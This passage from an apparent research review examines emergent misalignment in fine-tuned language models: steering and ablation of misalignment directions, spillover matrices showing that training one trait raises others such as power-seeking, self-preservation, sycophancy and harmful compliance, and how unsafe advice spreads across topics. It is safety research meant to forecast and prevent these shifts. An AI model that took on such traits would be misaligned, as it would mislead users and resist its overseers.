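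Drake and Eberstadt suggest that projection helps when misalignment is a shortcut for learning a different task, such as writing insecure code, but may backfire when the training answers are openly harmful. The steering result doesn't establish that projection backfires, since it didn't involve projection. Nadaf's results also count against a general rule that projection backfires on openly harmful answers, because it prevented misalignment from openly bad financial and sports advice. But Nadaf used LoRA, and a fully fine-tuned model may behave differently. The increase under subtraction comes from one small model and one dataset, so it is best read as a warning that subtracting a direction during training can make a model worse.

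### Why adding and deleting a direction can both protect

Deleting a misalignment direction helps, which is surprising if adding it protects a model and subtracting it makes matters worse. *Persona Vectors* suggests that a well-behaved model's activations may have a negative projection on a harmful trait direction before fine-tuning, so deleting the direction raises the projection to zero. If the projection was −3, the deletion has the same immediate effect as adding 3 units of the direction, so it could work like preventative steering.

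Experiments with variants of concept ablation tested this by separating its effects on activations and gradients. One variant changed the activations as before but let the full gradient through. Another left the activations unchanged and removed only the gradient along the chosen directions.

| Variant | Activations | Gradient | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | Direction deleted | Direction deleted | Reduced in both models |
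| Activations only | Direction deleted | Unchanged | Slightly weaker than full ablation in one model, no reduction in the other |
| Gradient only | Unchanged | Direction deleted | Recovered most of the reduction in the model where the activations-only variant failed |

Deletion can work in at least two ways. In one model, changing the activations was nearly enough, which fits the steering explanation. In the other, blocking the learning signal accounted for most of the effect. The researchers don't know why the models differed. An obvious check is the sign of the original projection, which must be negative in the first model if the steering explanation is right. Once the directions are known, this check needs only the original model, so it could help predict which variant will work.

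The gradient-only result seems to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that removing the gradient along an evil direction barely reduced evil. The results may differ because Grant and colleagues built their directions from prompts, whereas concept ablation took its components from the changes that fine-tuning had made. Removing the gradient along a direction can help only if training would otherwise use that direction. Preventative steering depends less on matching those changes, because any vector that makes the unwanted behaviour more likely can reduce the pressure to learn it.

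The steering explanation might also account for the bad financial advice that disappeared in Nadaf's experiment. If the original model's activations were on the cautious side of the persona subspace, deleting the subspace would have made reckless answers easier to produce, and training would have changed the weights less. Restoring the subspace for testing would then have brought back the caution. Deleting a random subspace would not have this effect, so Nadaf's control can't rule out this explanation.

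### Control without a forecast

These experiments show that a direction can be necessary for several behaviours to form. To forecast joint change, one also needs to know how strongly each behaviour depends on the direction and how far a dataset will move the model along it. Suppose that training on dataset $D$ changes trait $j$ by

$$\Delta_j(D) = a_j s_D + r_j(D)$$

where $s_D$ is the movement along the shared direction, $a_j$ is the trait's response to that movement, and $r_j(D)$ is everything that happens by other routes. Projecting out the direction during training sets $s_D$ to zero. If the other routes contribute little, a trait with $a_j = 1$ and a trait with $a_j = -0.5$ will both stop changing. The experiment shows that both depend on the direction, but the result is the same whether they would have risen together or moved in opposite directions.

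Nadaf's data illustrate this gap. Without the projection, misaligned answers appeared in 58 of 83 groups of related test questions, at rates of up to nearly half. With the projection, the rate was zero in every group. The projection identified something that all the misalignment depended on, but it did not show which groups would be affected without it or how badly.

Injecting a direction into the original model and measuring how each trait responds could provide more information about the $a_j$. Nadaf measured only overall misalignment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the responses of individual traits would match the effects of fine-tuning. The size of the effect depends on the injection strength. At a strength of 0.30, the injected model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions, by 36 percentage points on average.

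Estimating $s_D$ before training is also difficult. Drake and Eberstadt steered the original 32-billion-parameter model slightly towards misalignment and measured how its loss on a dataset changed. A negative slope means that the steering makes the training answers easier to predict. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and about zero for a random direction. It was −0.37 for secure code, although training on secure code produced almost no misalignment. A developer would therefore need a harmless dataset of the same kind for comparison to know that −0.52 was steep.

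## Direction similarity against measured spillover among traits

Predicting which traits will change together requires knowing how training on one trait affects all the others. Hunter and colleagues measured this directly for 24 traits in three models, so researchers can now test geometric forecasts against those measurements.

### Measuring the spillover matrix

The traits include power-seeking, sycophancy, cooperation, caring about animals and claiming to be sentient. For each one, Hunter and colleagues prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. Every question had two reference answers, one showing a lot of the trait and one showing little, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of them. An answer meant to show cooperation may also be modest or rule-abiding, so the researchers scored every reference answer for all the other traits and removed or rewrote questions whose answers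 differed too much on more than one unintended trait.

They then raised each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight example answers placed before the question
- supervised fine-tuning on the 50 answers that show the trait
- reinforcement learning, by a method called GRPO, with the trait's score as the reward

The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They applied both kinds of training to all three models and each kind of prompting to two. After each run, a judge model scored the answers to the test questions for all 24 traits, and these scores filled one row of the matrix.

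Each cell of the matrix holds a spillover score, $S(A \to B)$, which is the change in trait B from the model's baseline after raising trait A. The unit is "logit-z". The logit of a score $p$ between 0 and 1 is $\log(p/(1-p))$, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.75 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 as 0.20. Standardising these logits then puts traits whose scores vary by different amounts on a common scale.

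The researchers excluded runs that failed to raise the trait they targeted. This removed ten of the 72 supervised runs, six of which targeted agreeableness or caring about users or animals. The other 62 contain 1,426 effects on untargeted traits. Across all four methods, a typical run moved other traits about a quarter as much as the targeted one.

The researchers judged forecasts by Spearman's rank correlation. They ranked the cells by predicted and by measured spillover, and compared the two rankings:

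$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells and $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $k$. A forecast that swaps the top two of four cells and ranks the others correctly scores 0.8. Doubling every predicted effect doesn't change the score, so the measure suits cosines, which have no natural unit of behaviour.

### What predicts spillover from supervised fine-tuning

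| Forecast | Rank correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| Same experiment on other models | 0.71 |
| Drift: average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| System prompts that ask for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no target trait | 0.34 |
| Human personality correlations | 0.32 |
| Models' predictions of their own spillover | 0.24 |
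| Symmetry: the reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires repeating the whole experiment on a different model. All three models trained on the same answers, so their agreement may come from the data as much as from anything the models share.

System prompts predicted spillover as well as drift did, and they need no fine-tuning. In this method, researchers prompt the original model to show trait A and score its answers for trait B. The result is mildly encouraging for geometry, because trait directions are built from the same kind of prompt and the activations behind those answers may contain similar information, though turning that information into a forecast is a separate problem.

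Claude made its forecasts under several sets of instructions. One set told it to assume that traits are linear directions, that spillover is proportional to their alignment, and that opposite traits have mirror-image effects. But Claude could read only the test definitions, questions and scoring rules. It couldn't run code or inspect activations, so it had to guess how the directions were arranged. Its forecasts were best when it reasoned about subliminal transmission or had no framework. The geometry instructions did not produce the best forecasts, which is evidence about Claude's guesses but not much evidence about real directions.

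The forecast from human personality is more relevant to geometry than it looks. Claude gave each trait a vector $\ell$ of loadings on six factors drawn from personality research, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and computed

$$\hat S(A \to B) = 0.8\,\cos(\ell_A,\ell_B)\,r_A r_B$$

where $r$ is a weight below 1 for traits with weak human counterparts. This is a cosine forecast, with vectors set by hand instead of extracted from a model. It did quite well at predicting effects on narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.71. For effects on self-preservation the figure was −0.14.

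*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.76 between the similarities among 385 trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and human trait similarities. Cosines between these directions could still predict spillover much better or worse than human trait correlations, which predict it poorly (a correlation of 0.32). Even if both figures came from the same traits and the same model, the correlation between cosines and spillover could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.86.

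### Drift as a measured baseline

The drift forecast for the effect of A on B is the average effect on B of training on every other trait:

$$\hat S(A \to B) = \operatorname{mean}_{A' \neq A,\,B}\; S(A' \to B)$$

It gives almost the same row for every trained trait, but it outperforms everything else in the table except system prompts and the experiment on other models, which tie with it.

To measure how much of this happens under any training, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on data built the same way but targeting no trait. These neutral runs shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover does. Across traits and models, the neutral shifts correlated with drift at 0.46. The table shows three of the larger changes in Qwen3.5-9B.

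| Trait | Drift | Shift after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The shifts from training on neutral data have the same signs but are much smaller, so training itself explains only part of the drift. The trait datasets may share something that the neutral ones lack, perhaps just that every answer shows *some* trait strongly, which a well-trained assistant rarely does.

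In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moves the model back towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, it correlates at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Hunter and colleagues suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes part of the character that post-training gave the model. Drake and Eberstadt found the same shift towards the base model in activations. This is a rare case in which behavioural and geometric results match, and it suggests that anyone with both versions of a model could forecast drift with little effort by measuring how their traits differ before fine-tuning.

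Trait shifts also depend on which model wrote the training data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers by three other models. Where the writer had more of a trait than Llama, Llama tended to gain it. The correlation was 0.90 for answers by Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but 0.38 for Nemotron-120B, which is no better than chance. The preference data that made OLMo 3 sycophantic similarly contained no visible sycophancy. Projection difference compares the writer with the model being trained in activation space, so in principle it should detect the writer's traits.

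Drift is less visible in some other experiments. Domingues and colleagues trained controls for 12 of their 13 datasets on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, and the controls' scores on the eight misaligned behaviours barely changed. They used one-twentieth of the learning rate used on the 24 traits. They also counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, so their measure would seldom detect a moderate change of character.

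Steering seems to produce much less of this shared movement. When Ong and colleagues predicted each behaviour's response from its average response to other steering directions, the rank correlations were only 0.15 to 0.26. They scored their forecasts one steered behaviour at a time, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with 0.58, but the gap is large. A forecast that works for steering therefore still has to account for drift when applied to fine-tuning.

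### How much asymmetry costs a cosine forecast

The reverse effect predicts spillover from supervised fine-tuning at only 0.18. Because raw cosines are symmetric, this counts against them, though a short calculation shows that it does so less strongly than it first appears.

Any matrix of effects $S$ splits into a symmetric part $P = (S + S^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $Q = (S - S^\top)/2$. If each effect $S_{ij}$ has an ordinary correlation of $r$ with its reverse $S_{ji}$, then $P$ contains $(1+r)/2$ of the variance. Treating 0.18 as an ordinary correlation gives a share of 0.59. A perfect forecast of the symmetric part would then correlate with the full matrix at $\sqrt{0.59}$, or about 0.77, so a symmetric score could in theory still beat every forecast in the table.

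Drift explains some of the asymmetry, but not all of it. If nearly every fine-tune makes a model more compliant with harmful requests, then cooperation training will raise compliance, while compliance training need not affect cooperation. But a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to only about a third of the variance, and if the other two-thirds were perfectly symmetric, the reverse effect would correlate with spillover at roughly 0.66. The rest of the asymmetry must come from noise, from some runs changing the model more than others, and from effects that really go one way. With one training run per trait and model, it's hard to say how much is noise.

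Reinforcement learning produced much more symmetric spillover, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two directions. A formula from evolutionary biology may help to explain why. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a training step changes the average level $T$ of a trait by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is the trait score of an answer and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, in the form that holds for traits one can judge from the text alone. If highly rewarded answers also tend to flatter the user, flattery becomes more common even though nobody rewarded it.

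Suppose the reward is trait A, and training multiplies the probability of each answer by $1 + \eta(s_A - \bar s_A)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The change in B is then $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$, and rewarding B would change A by the same amount. Real GRPO only approximates this, and Hunter's runs trained on questions about A and tested on questions about B, so perfect symmetry would be surprising. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency toward symmetry, because another model wrote the answers, and the traits may correlate differently in that model. This explanation is plausible but untested.

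Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation tracked this change closely, but it can only do so step by step, because computing $\omega$ requires the model after each update. To forecast the change before training, one would have to replace $\omega$ with the reward and measure the reward's covariance with the trait in the original model's answers. This method requires no trait directions, so it would be a useful alternative to geometry-based prediction for reinforcement learning.

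### Benign training with harmful effects

Some of the largest errors in the human-personality forecast are on traits that seem safe to train. Most of the measured effects below are averages over the models.

| Trained trait | Affected trait | Forecast from human personality | Measured spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Complying with harmful requests | Negative | +0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | Negative | +0.62 |
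| Cooperation | Agreeableness | Positive | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Caring about the user | Positive | −0.52 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | About 0 | −2.2 |
| Honesty and humility | Narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty and humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty and humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |

Raw cosines would probably give the wrong prediction for cooperation too. Nghiem and colleagues found positive cosines among the desirable traits they extracted. Cooperation wasn't one of those traits, but its direction very likely has a positive cosine with agreeableness.

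Some of the side effects of cooperation training may have little to do with cooperation. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift alone, meaning the change that almost any training would cause, raises harmful compliance by 0.56, two-thirds of the 0.84 increase measured after cooperation training. Drift in that model also lowers caring about the user by 0.99, more than cooperation training lowered it on average. Isolating the effect of cooperation itself would require comparing each model's results with its own drift. This distinction hardly matters to a developer, since the model has become more compliant either way, but it is important for forecasting because the cosine between cooperation and compliance cannot account for changes caused by drift.

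Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, one of the more worrying results. However, benign training also raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait, so it may be easy to raise.

Spitefulness shows a clearer one-way effect. Training on it raised harmful compliance by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. But training on narcissism, power-seeking or acquiring resources changed spitefulness by at most 0.17. The human-personality forecast, which is symmetric, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the effects of spitefulness training and −0.26 with the changes in spitefulness after other training.

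### Three behavioural factors

Hunter and colleagues also asked whether traits move in groups. They used exploratory factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, behind many test scores. It approximates the change in each trait as a weighted sum of the factors, whose weights are called the trait's loadings. They applied it to 19 traits and 73 to 89 runs per model, covering all four methods of raising a trait. They first subtracted the average spillover for each method, which removes much of the drift.

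| Factor | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as the others rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), taking risks (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) | – |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), caring about animals (0.59) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44), neuroticism (−0.43) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) | – |

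Together the factors account for about half of the variance, and they are similar across the three models. The similarity between each model's loadings and those of the other two was at least 0.92 for every factor, compared with 0.58 for the top 5% of shuffled data. The number of factors is less certain. A standard test supported three factors in each of the two Qwen models and four in Nemotron, but only one or two when the researchers used just the supervised runs that raised a trait.

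Sycophancy groups with narcissism and power-seeking, though one might have expected it to group with agreeableness. A developer who saw sycophancy rise after fine-tuning would therefore have reason to check for power-seeking too. Predicting joint change this way requires a measured change in behaviour, as well as many earlier runs to establish the pattern.

Training on one trait also may not move another that shares its factor, since both may be responding to the same outside influences. The factors barely capture self-preservation, with no loading above 0.07 in absolute value.

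### The test of activation shifts

Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait, to test whether the groups of traits also appear in the model's activations. They ran every copy on 50 neutral prompts and averaged the shift in activations at layer 31. The 276 pairwise cosines between the shifts were all positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, and a shared drift axis accounted for 52% of the length of each shift.

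That much shared drift will make most cosines positive, but it wouldn't hide true opposites. If two shifts of length 1 both have a part of length 0.52 along the same axis, and the remaining parts have a cosine of $c$, the cosine of the whole shifts is

$$0.52^2 + (1 - 0.52^2)\,c \approx 0.27 + 0.73\,c$$

If two remainders are exactly opposite, $c$ is −1 and the total is −0.46. The total is negative whenever $c$ is below about −0.37. Every measured cosine was positive, so probably no two remainders were strongly opposed.

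The researchers confirmed this by removing the shared axis. Traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were then no more opposed than random pairs ($p = 0.68$). They also searched the activation shifts for six behavioural factors from this earlier version of the experiment. Only one, empathy, appeared as an axis more clearly than expected by chance. Results were consistent across layers 18 and 27.

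These are poor results for geometry, but the test was narrow. Its "opposites" were different traits that moved in opposite directions in the factor analysis, such as honest humility and utilitarian ethics. A more direct test would compare a model trained to be sycophantic with one trained to be blunt. The later experiment includes supervised runs that lowered seven of the traits, so suitable models exist, but the activation test didn't use them.

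Another limitation is that the test measured shifts on neutral prompts. A model may represent spite only when someone has wronged it in the conversation, in which case neutral prompts would miss most of what it had learned. The test also used an older model and dataset than those used for the main spillover matrix.

Most importantly, the test compared shifts measured after training. A forecast needs trait directions from the original model, or projections of the training data onto them, and the test used neither. Two fine-tunes can shift activations in similar directions overall but differ along the few directions that matter for behaviour.

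Nghiem and colleagues did extract their directions beforehand. When they projected the activation shifts of 48 fine-tunes onto seven trait directions, they too found a dominant axis, which explained 78.6% of the variation. Overlap between the trait directions can't account for this, because one axis still explained at least 67% after they corrected for the overlap. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless maths and training on bad medical advice moved the model in nearly the same direction in this space, but by different distances. Projections onto trait directions may therefore give similar profiles for very different datasets, much as the drift forecast does.

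The smaller differences still matter. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. Their profiles over the seven traits distinguished the two runs.

### Cosines against a measured matrix

Two studies have compared direction similarity with a full matrix of measured cross-effects, though neither involved ordinary fine-tuning on behavioural traits. In the first, a steering study by Ong and colleagues, raw cosine similarity predicted these effects poorly, and the best of five alternative measures explained only 23% of the variation. Whitening the space first helped most on the Gemma models but not on Qwen, so choosing the right measure required the matrix it was supposed to predict. Cosine similarity to a refusal direction was also a poor safety check, because it did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal.

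The researchers predicted the side effects of a new steering direction much better when they copied the measured effects of the existing direction with the highest cosine to it than when they used the cosines themselves as the forecast. The rank correlations were 0.47 to 0.52 for copying and 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosines. Two similar directions tend to have similar effects on everything else, even though their cosine is a poor guide to how much each trait moves the other. Someone could try the same method with fine-tuning by using the measured spillover of the most similar trait as the forecast.

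The second study comes closer to fine-tuning. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave a teacher model a favourite colour, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on those numbers. They did this for 30 colours and measured how much each student's probability of naming every colour changed. They repeated the experiment with cities, animals and trees.

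Students often acquired a preference for a colour close to the one their teacher preferred. If the teacher preferred emerald, the student's preference for green could increase more than its preference for emerald. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's log-probability of answering "red" rose by 10.89 nats, while that of "vermilion" rose by only 0.16.

Zhao and Zhong then tried to predict these matrices from the original model. For each teacher preference, they recorded how its system prompt shifted the activations just before the model wrote numbers. For each possible answer, they trained a second vector that makes the model more likely to give that answer. The table shows how well three measures correlated with the changes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

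| Measure from the original model | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Effect of steering with the first vector | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of the teachers' number choices | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.78 is strong for a cosine, but only one of the four groups, colours, reached it. For trees, the cosine accounts for 8% of the variation. The correlations also include each preference's effect on itself, which should be easier to predict than its effect on the others. That probably isn't the main reason colours did well, since the steering measure still correlated at 0.74 at the end of a training run when the researchers excluded those self-effects.

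Before computing the correlations, they subtracted the average of every row and column, which removes the drift that any training on numbers would cause. The cosines therefore predicted differences between preferences beyond that drift. Because each preference has one vector for its teacher and another for its answer, the cosine from emerald to green can differ from the cosine from green to emerald. Ong and colleagues separated pushing and reading for similar reasons.

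In another experiment, the researchers gave teachers two favourite colours at once. Before training, they sorted the pairs by the cosine between the two colours' vectors, with 50 pairs at 0.10 or higher and 50 at −0.10 or lower. They compared each student with a control student whose teacher simply loved "two colors". Among the similar pairs, 22% had one colour above the control and the other below it, compared with 58% of the opposed pairs. The cosine therefore roughly indicated whether two preferences would move together or apart.

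Drift dominated the early part of training here too. By step 43, the preference for blue, the model's usual favourite, had fallen under 29 of the 30 colour teachers. The steering measure's correlation with the changes was only 0.15 at that point, but it rose to 0.74 by step 471. Hunter's supervised runs on the Qwen models used 50 answers in batches of eight, so they lasted about seven steps. If behavioural traits follow the same course, geometry might predict spillover better after longer training. But an answer that openly shows a trait teaches it much faster than a list of numbers does, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.

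Preferences for colours, cities and trees are also simpler than dispositions. Each preference amounts to one word, and the words compete as answers to the same question. No study found so far compares trait-direction cosines or data projections with a spillover matrix for behavioural traits after ordinary fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues made a prediction in advance in their cross-trait test of preventative steering, but the test covered only two traits and the protection given by a vector. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which finds that some models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value, proposes that harmful training spreads because different kinds of harm are represented close together before training, but it leaves testing this to future work.

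The missing test would take little work. Hunter's reference answers already come in pairs that show much or little of each trait, as the difference-of-means method requires. Running them through the original model would give a direction $v_B$ for every trait. Comparing the 50 training answers for trait A with the model's own answers would give the displacement $d_A$, and the forecast for each cell would be $\langle v_B, d_A\rangle$. The forecasts would have to beat 0.58 to improve on drift. They should also predict what remains after subtracting drift from the measured spillover, because Claude wrote most of the training answers and its style would give every displacement a shared component.

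## How far one trait spreads across topics

A model trained on reckless medical advice may also give reckless advice about wiring a house. Only the topic changes, not the trait, so this spread should be easier to predict than spillover from one trait to another. Olina Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026) that how often a trait appears in the training topic predicts fairly well how often it appears in other topics, and that roughly the same formula works for different models.

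### A straight line between two topics

Mukherjee's group fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. In some runs, they trained the models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner to learn skateboarding tricks on stairs without protective gear. In others, they trained sycophancy, using legal or medical answers that endorsed a user's mistaken belief. A judge model measured how often each fine-tuned model showed the trait on new questions about the training topic and on topics absent from training, such as cooking, home repair and cybersecurity. The group varied the learning rate by up to a factor of a million, and on the largest model they also varied the amount of data, the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

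A straight line can't relate two percentages over their whole range, because neither can go below 0 or above 100. The researchers therefore converted each rate with the probit transform. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The probit of a rate $p$ is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the value of $z$ that gives that share. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The transform stretches the two ends of the scale, where percentages have little room to move. After the transform, the rates inside and outside the training topic fell close to a line:

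$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

This example uses a slope $\beta$ of 0.6, close to those measured from medical advice to home repair, and an invented intercept $\alpha$ of −0.8. If a model gives unsafe medical advice 84.1% of the time, the probit of that rate is 1. The predicted probit for home repair is then −0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, which corresponds to a rate of $\Phi(-0.2)$, or 42%. If the medical rate is 50%, the predicted home repair rate falls to 21%.

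Rates of exactly 0 or 100% would have infinite probits, so the researchers calculated the rate as $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$, where $k$ of the $n$ answers showed the trait. With no unsafe answers out of 256, this gives a rate of 0.19% and a probit of −2.89.

The method comes from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested thousands of trained models on images like their training data and on images from other sources. The probits of the two accuracies usually fell on a line, and changing a model's size, training time or regularisation only moved it along that line. But some pairs of datasets had no such line. In one set of tissue samples, models that were 95% accurate on samples from the hospitals in their training data were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on samples from a new hospital. Some pairs of topics may likewise have no usable line,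 and finding out requires training several models.

### Accuracy on new models

For each pair of topics, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to the runs of all five models. In all 14 pairs in their main analysis, $R^2$ was at least 0.9, so the line explained at least 90% of the variation in the probits. The wide range of learning rates probably raised these values. Some models learned almost nothing and others gave unsafe answers nearly every time, so a line through all of them can fit well and still be imprecise for models that learned similar amounts.

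Predicting a model left out of the fit is harder. The researchers fitted each line to four models, then used it to predict the fifth model's rates on the new topic from its rates on the training topic. In this test, an $R^2$ of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the held-out model's own average, and a negative $R^2$ means they are worse.

| Trait | Median $R^2$ on held-out models | Tests with a negative $R^2$ | Median error |
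|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 0.67 | 7 of 50 | 10.1 percentage points |
| Sycophancy | 0.94 | 0 of 40 | 9.9 percentage points |

Holding out both Qwen models together barely changed the medians. The lowest score was −6.81, for OLMo trained on sports and tested on cooking. OLMo's rate on cooking hardly varied, so there was little to explain, but the typical error was still 14.3 points. With an error of about ten points, the predictions can distinguish a model that often gives unsafe advice from one that rarely does, but they can't show that a model is safe.

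The fitted lines may contribute little to the sycophancy result. They were all close to $p_{\text{out}} = p_{\text{in}}$, so predicting that a model will be as sycophantic on a new topic as on the old one would probably score nearly as well, without requiring any earlier runs.

A fitted line also works only with the judge used to fit it. The researchers rescored about 547,000 answers using the stricter standard that Betley's group used for emergent misalignment. The share counted as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%, although the rates still followed a line with a similar slope.

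This forecast uses only behaviour, with no activations, gradients or weights. It requires earlier fine-tunes to fit a line for each pair of topics, and the new model's rate on the training topic, which can only be measured once training has begun. It saves the work of testing every new model on every topic. Similarly, the results of other models predicted the spillover matrix of Hunter and colleagues better than drift did.

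### Which layers the training changes

If the line is fixed, a developer can make unsafe advice spread less only by teaching the model less of it. The usual training settings did little to change the line. In Qwen2.5-14B, slopes varied by at most 0.13 across settings of weight decay, which keeps weights small, and by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. When one run learned the data better than another and still stayed better aligned, its alignment advantage was at most about 4 points out of 100 on their larger sets of test questions.

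Two findings on insecure code seem to conflict with this. First, Drake and Eberstadt found a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not in their smaller models, which are closer in size to those Mukherjee's group used. Second, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, stopping training early usually avoided emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance, though this failed for medical advice, where misalignment and the task were inseparable. The early-stopping result is compatible with a fixed line if the intercept is very low. With a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −2.5, a model that shows the trained behaviour 84% of the time would show it elsewhere only 3% of the time.

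Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time, the slope generally fell as those layers moved up through the model. From medical advice to home repair, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the bottom three layers, nearest the input, and 0.37 when they trained the top three. Training the top three gave a lower slope than training the bottom three in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

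To see what these slopes mean, suppose the original model gives unsafe advice 2.3% of the time on both topics, so both lines start from that point.

| Unsafe rate on medicine | Predicted rate on home repair, slope 0.63 | Predicted rate on home repair, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2% | 2% |
| 15.9% | 9% | 5% |
| 50.0% | 23% | 10% |
| 84.1% | 46% | 19% |

Training the top layers instead of the bottom layers has little benefit until the model has learned a lot of unsafe advice, and real runs show the same pattern. The researchers paired top-layer and bottom-layer runs that had almost the same unsafe rate on the training topic. Across 1,450 pairs, training the top layers lowered the unsafe rate on other topics by a median of only 2 percentage points. Where both runs were unsafe at least half the time on the training topic, the median reduction was 28 points. About three-quarters of the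 pairs came from Qwen2.5-14B, so there is less evidence for the other four models.

Training only later layers may also limit the spread of useful skills. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training only later layers again gave lower slopes, this time between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on tests from other sources or in other languages. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be specific to harmful traits.

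Sycophancy did not follow this pattern. Models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the training topic, whether the researchers trained the bottom or the top layers. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice.

### Steering at different layers

The researchers tested whether a trait spreads most when training changes the layers where the trait's direction has the greatest effect. At every layer of Qwen2.5-14B, they computed a direction for unsafe advice as the difference between a misaligned copy's mean activations on bad and good medical answers. Then they steered the original model with each direction at several strengths and measured unsafe answers inside and outside medicine.

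Steering worked best in the middle layers and had little effect near the bottom or the top. With steering, the slope between topics showed no consistent trend with depth, but training the same model produced a slope that fell almost steadily from bottom to top. The layers where steering can bring out a trait are therefore a poor guide to the layers where training will make it spread.

This comparison covers one model and one trait. It is weakest at the bottom and top layers, where training differed most, because steering there produced too few unsafe answers to estimate a slope well. Still, the middle layers responded most to steering, but training them did not produce the steepest slope. Forecasters therefore have another reason to choose the layer for a trait direction carefully, since the layer that steers best may not best predict spread.

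### Topics and tasks

Topic may not be the best way to describe how far a trait has to spread. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated topic from task by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), which gave 12 datasets of harmful answers. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and tested each model on all 12 combinations.

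Misalignment spread fairly evenly across topics but much less evenly across tasks, and it was usually highest on the task used in training. It spread readily between advice and tutoring, in both directions, perhaps because both tasks involve telling the user what to do. The same pattern appeared in an artificial language that allowed exact control over the similarity of topics and tasks. A change of task sharply reduced the spread even between similar topics.

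*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* supports this with a more direct change to the data. Mingxuan Li and colleagues rewrote ordinary questions as coding requests, or the reverse, while keeping the content. For instance, a question about blood donation became a function that returns the same bad advice. The coding versions produced about half as much misalignment on the standard questions, which are phrased as ordinary chat.

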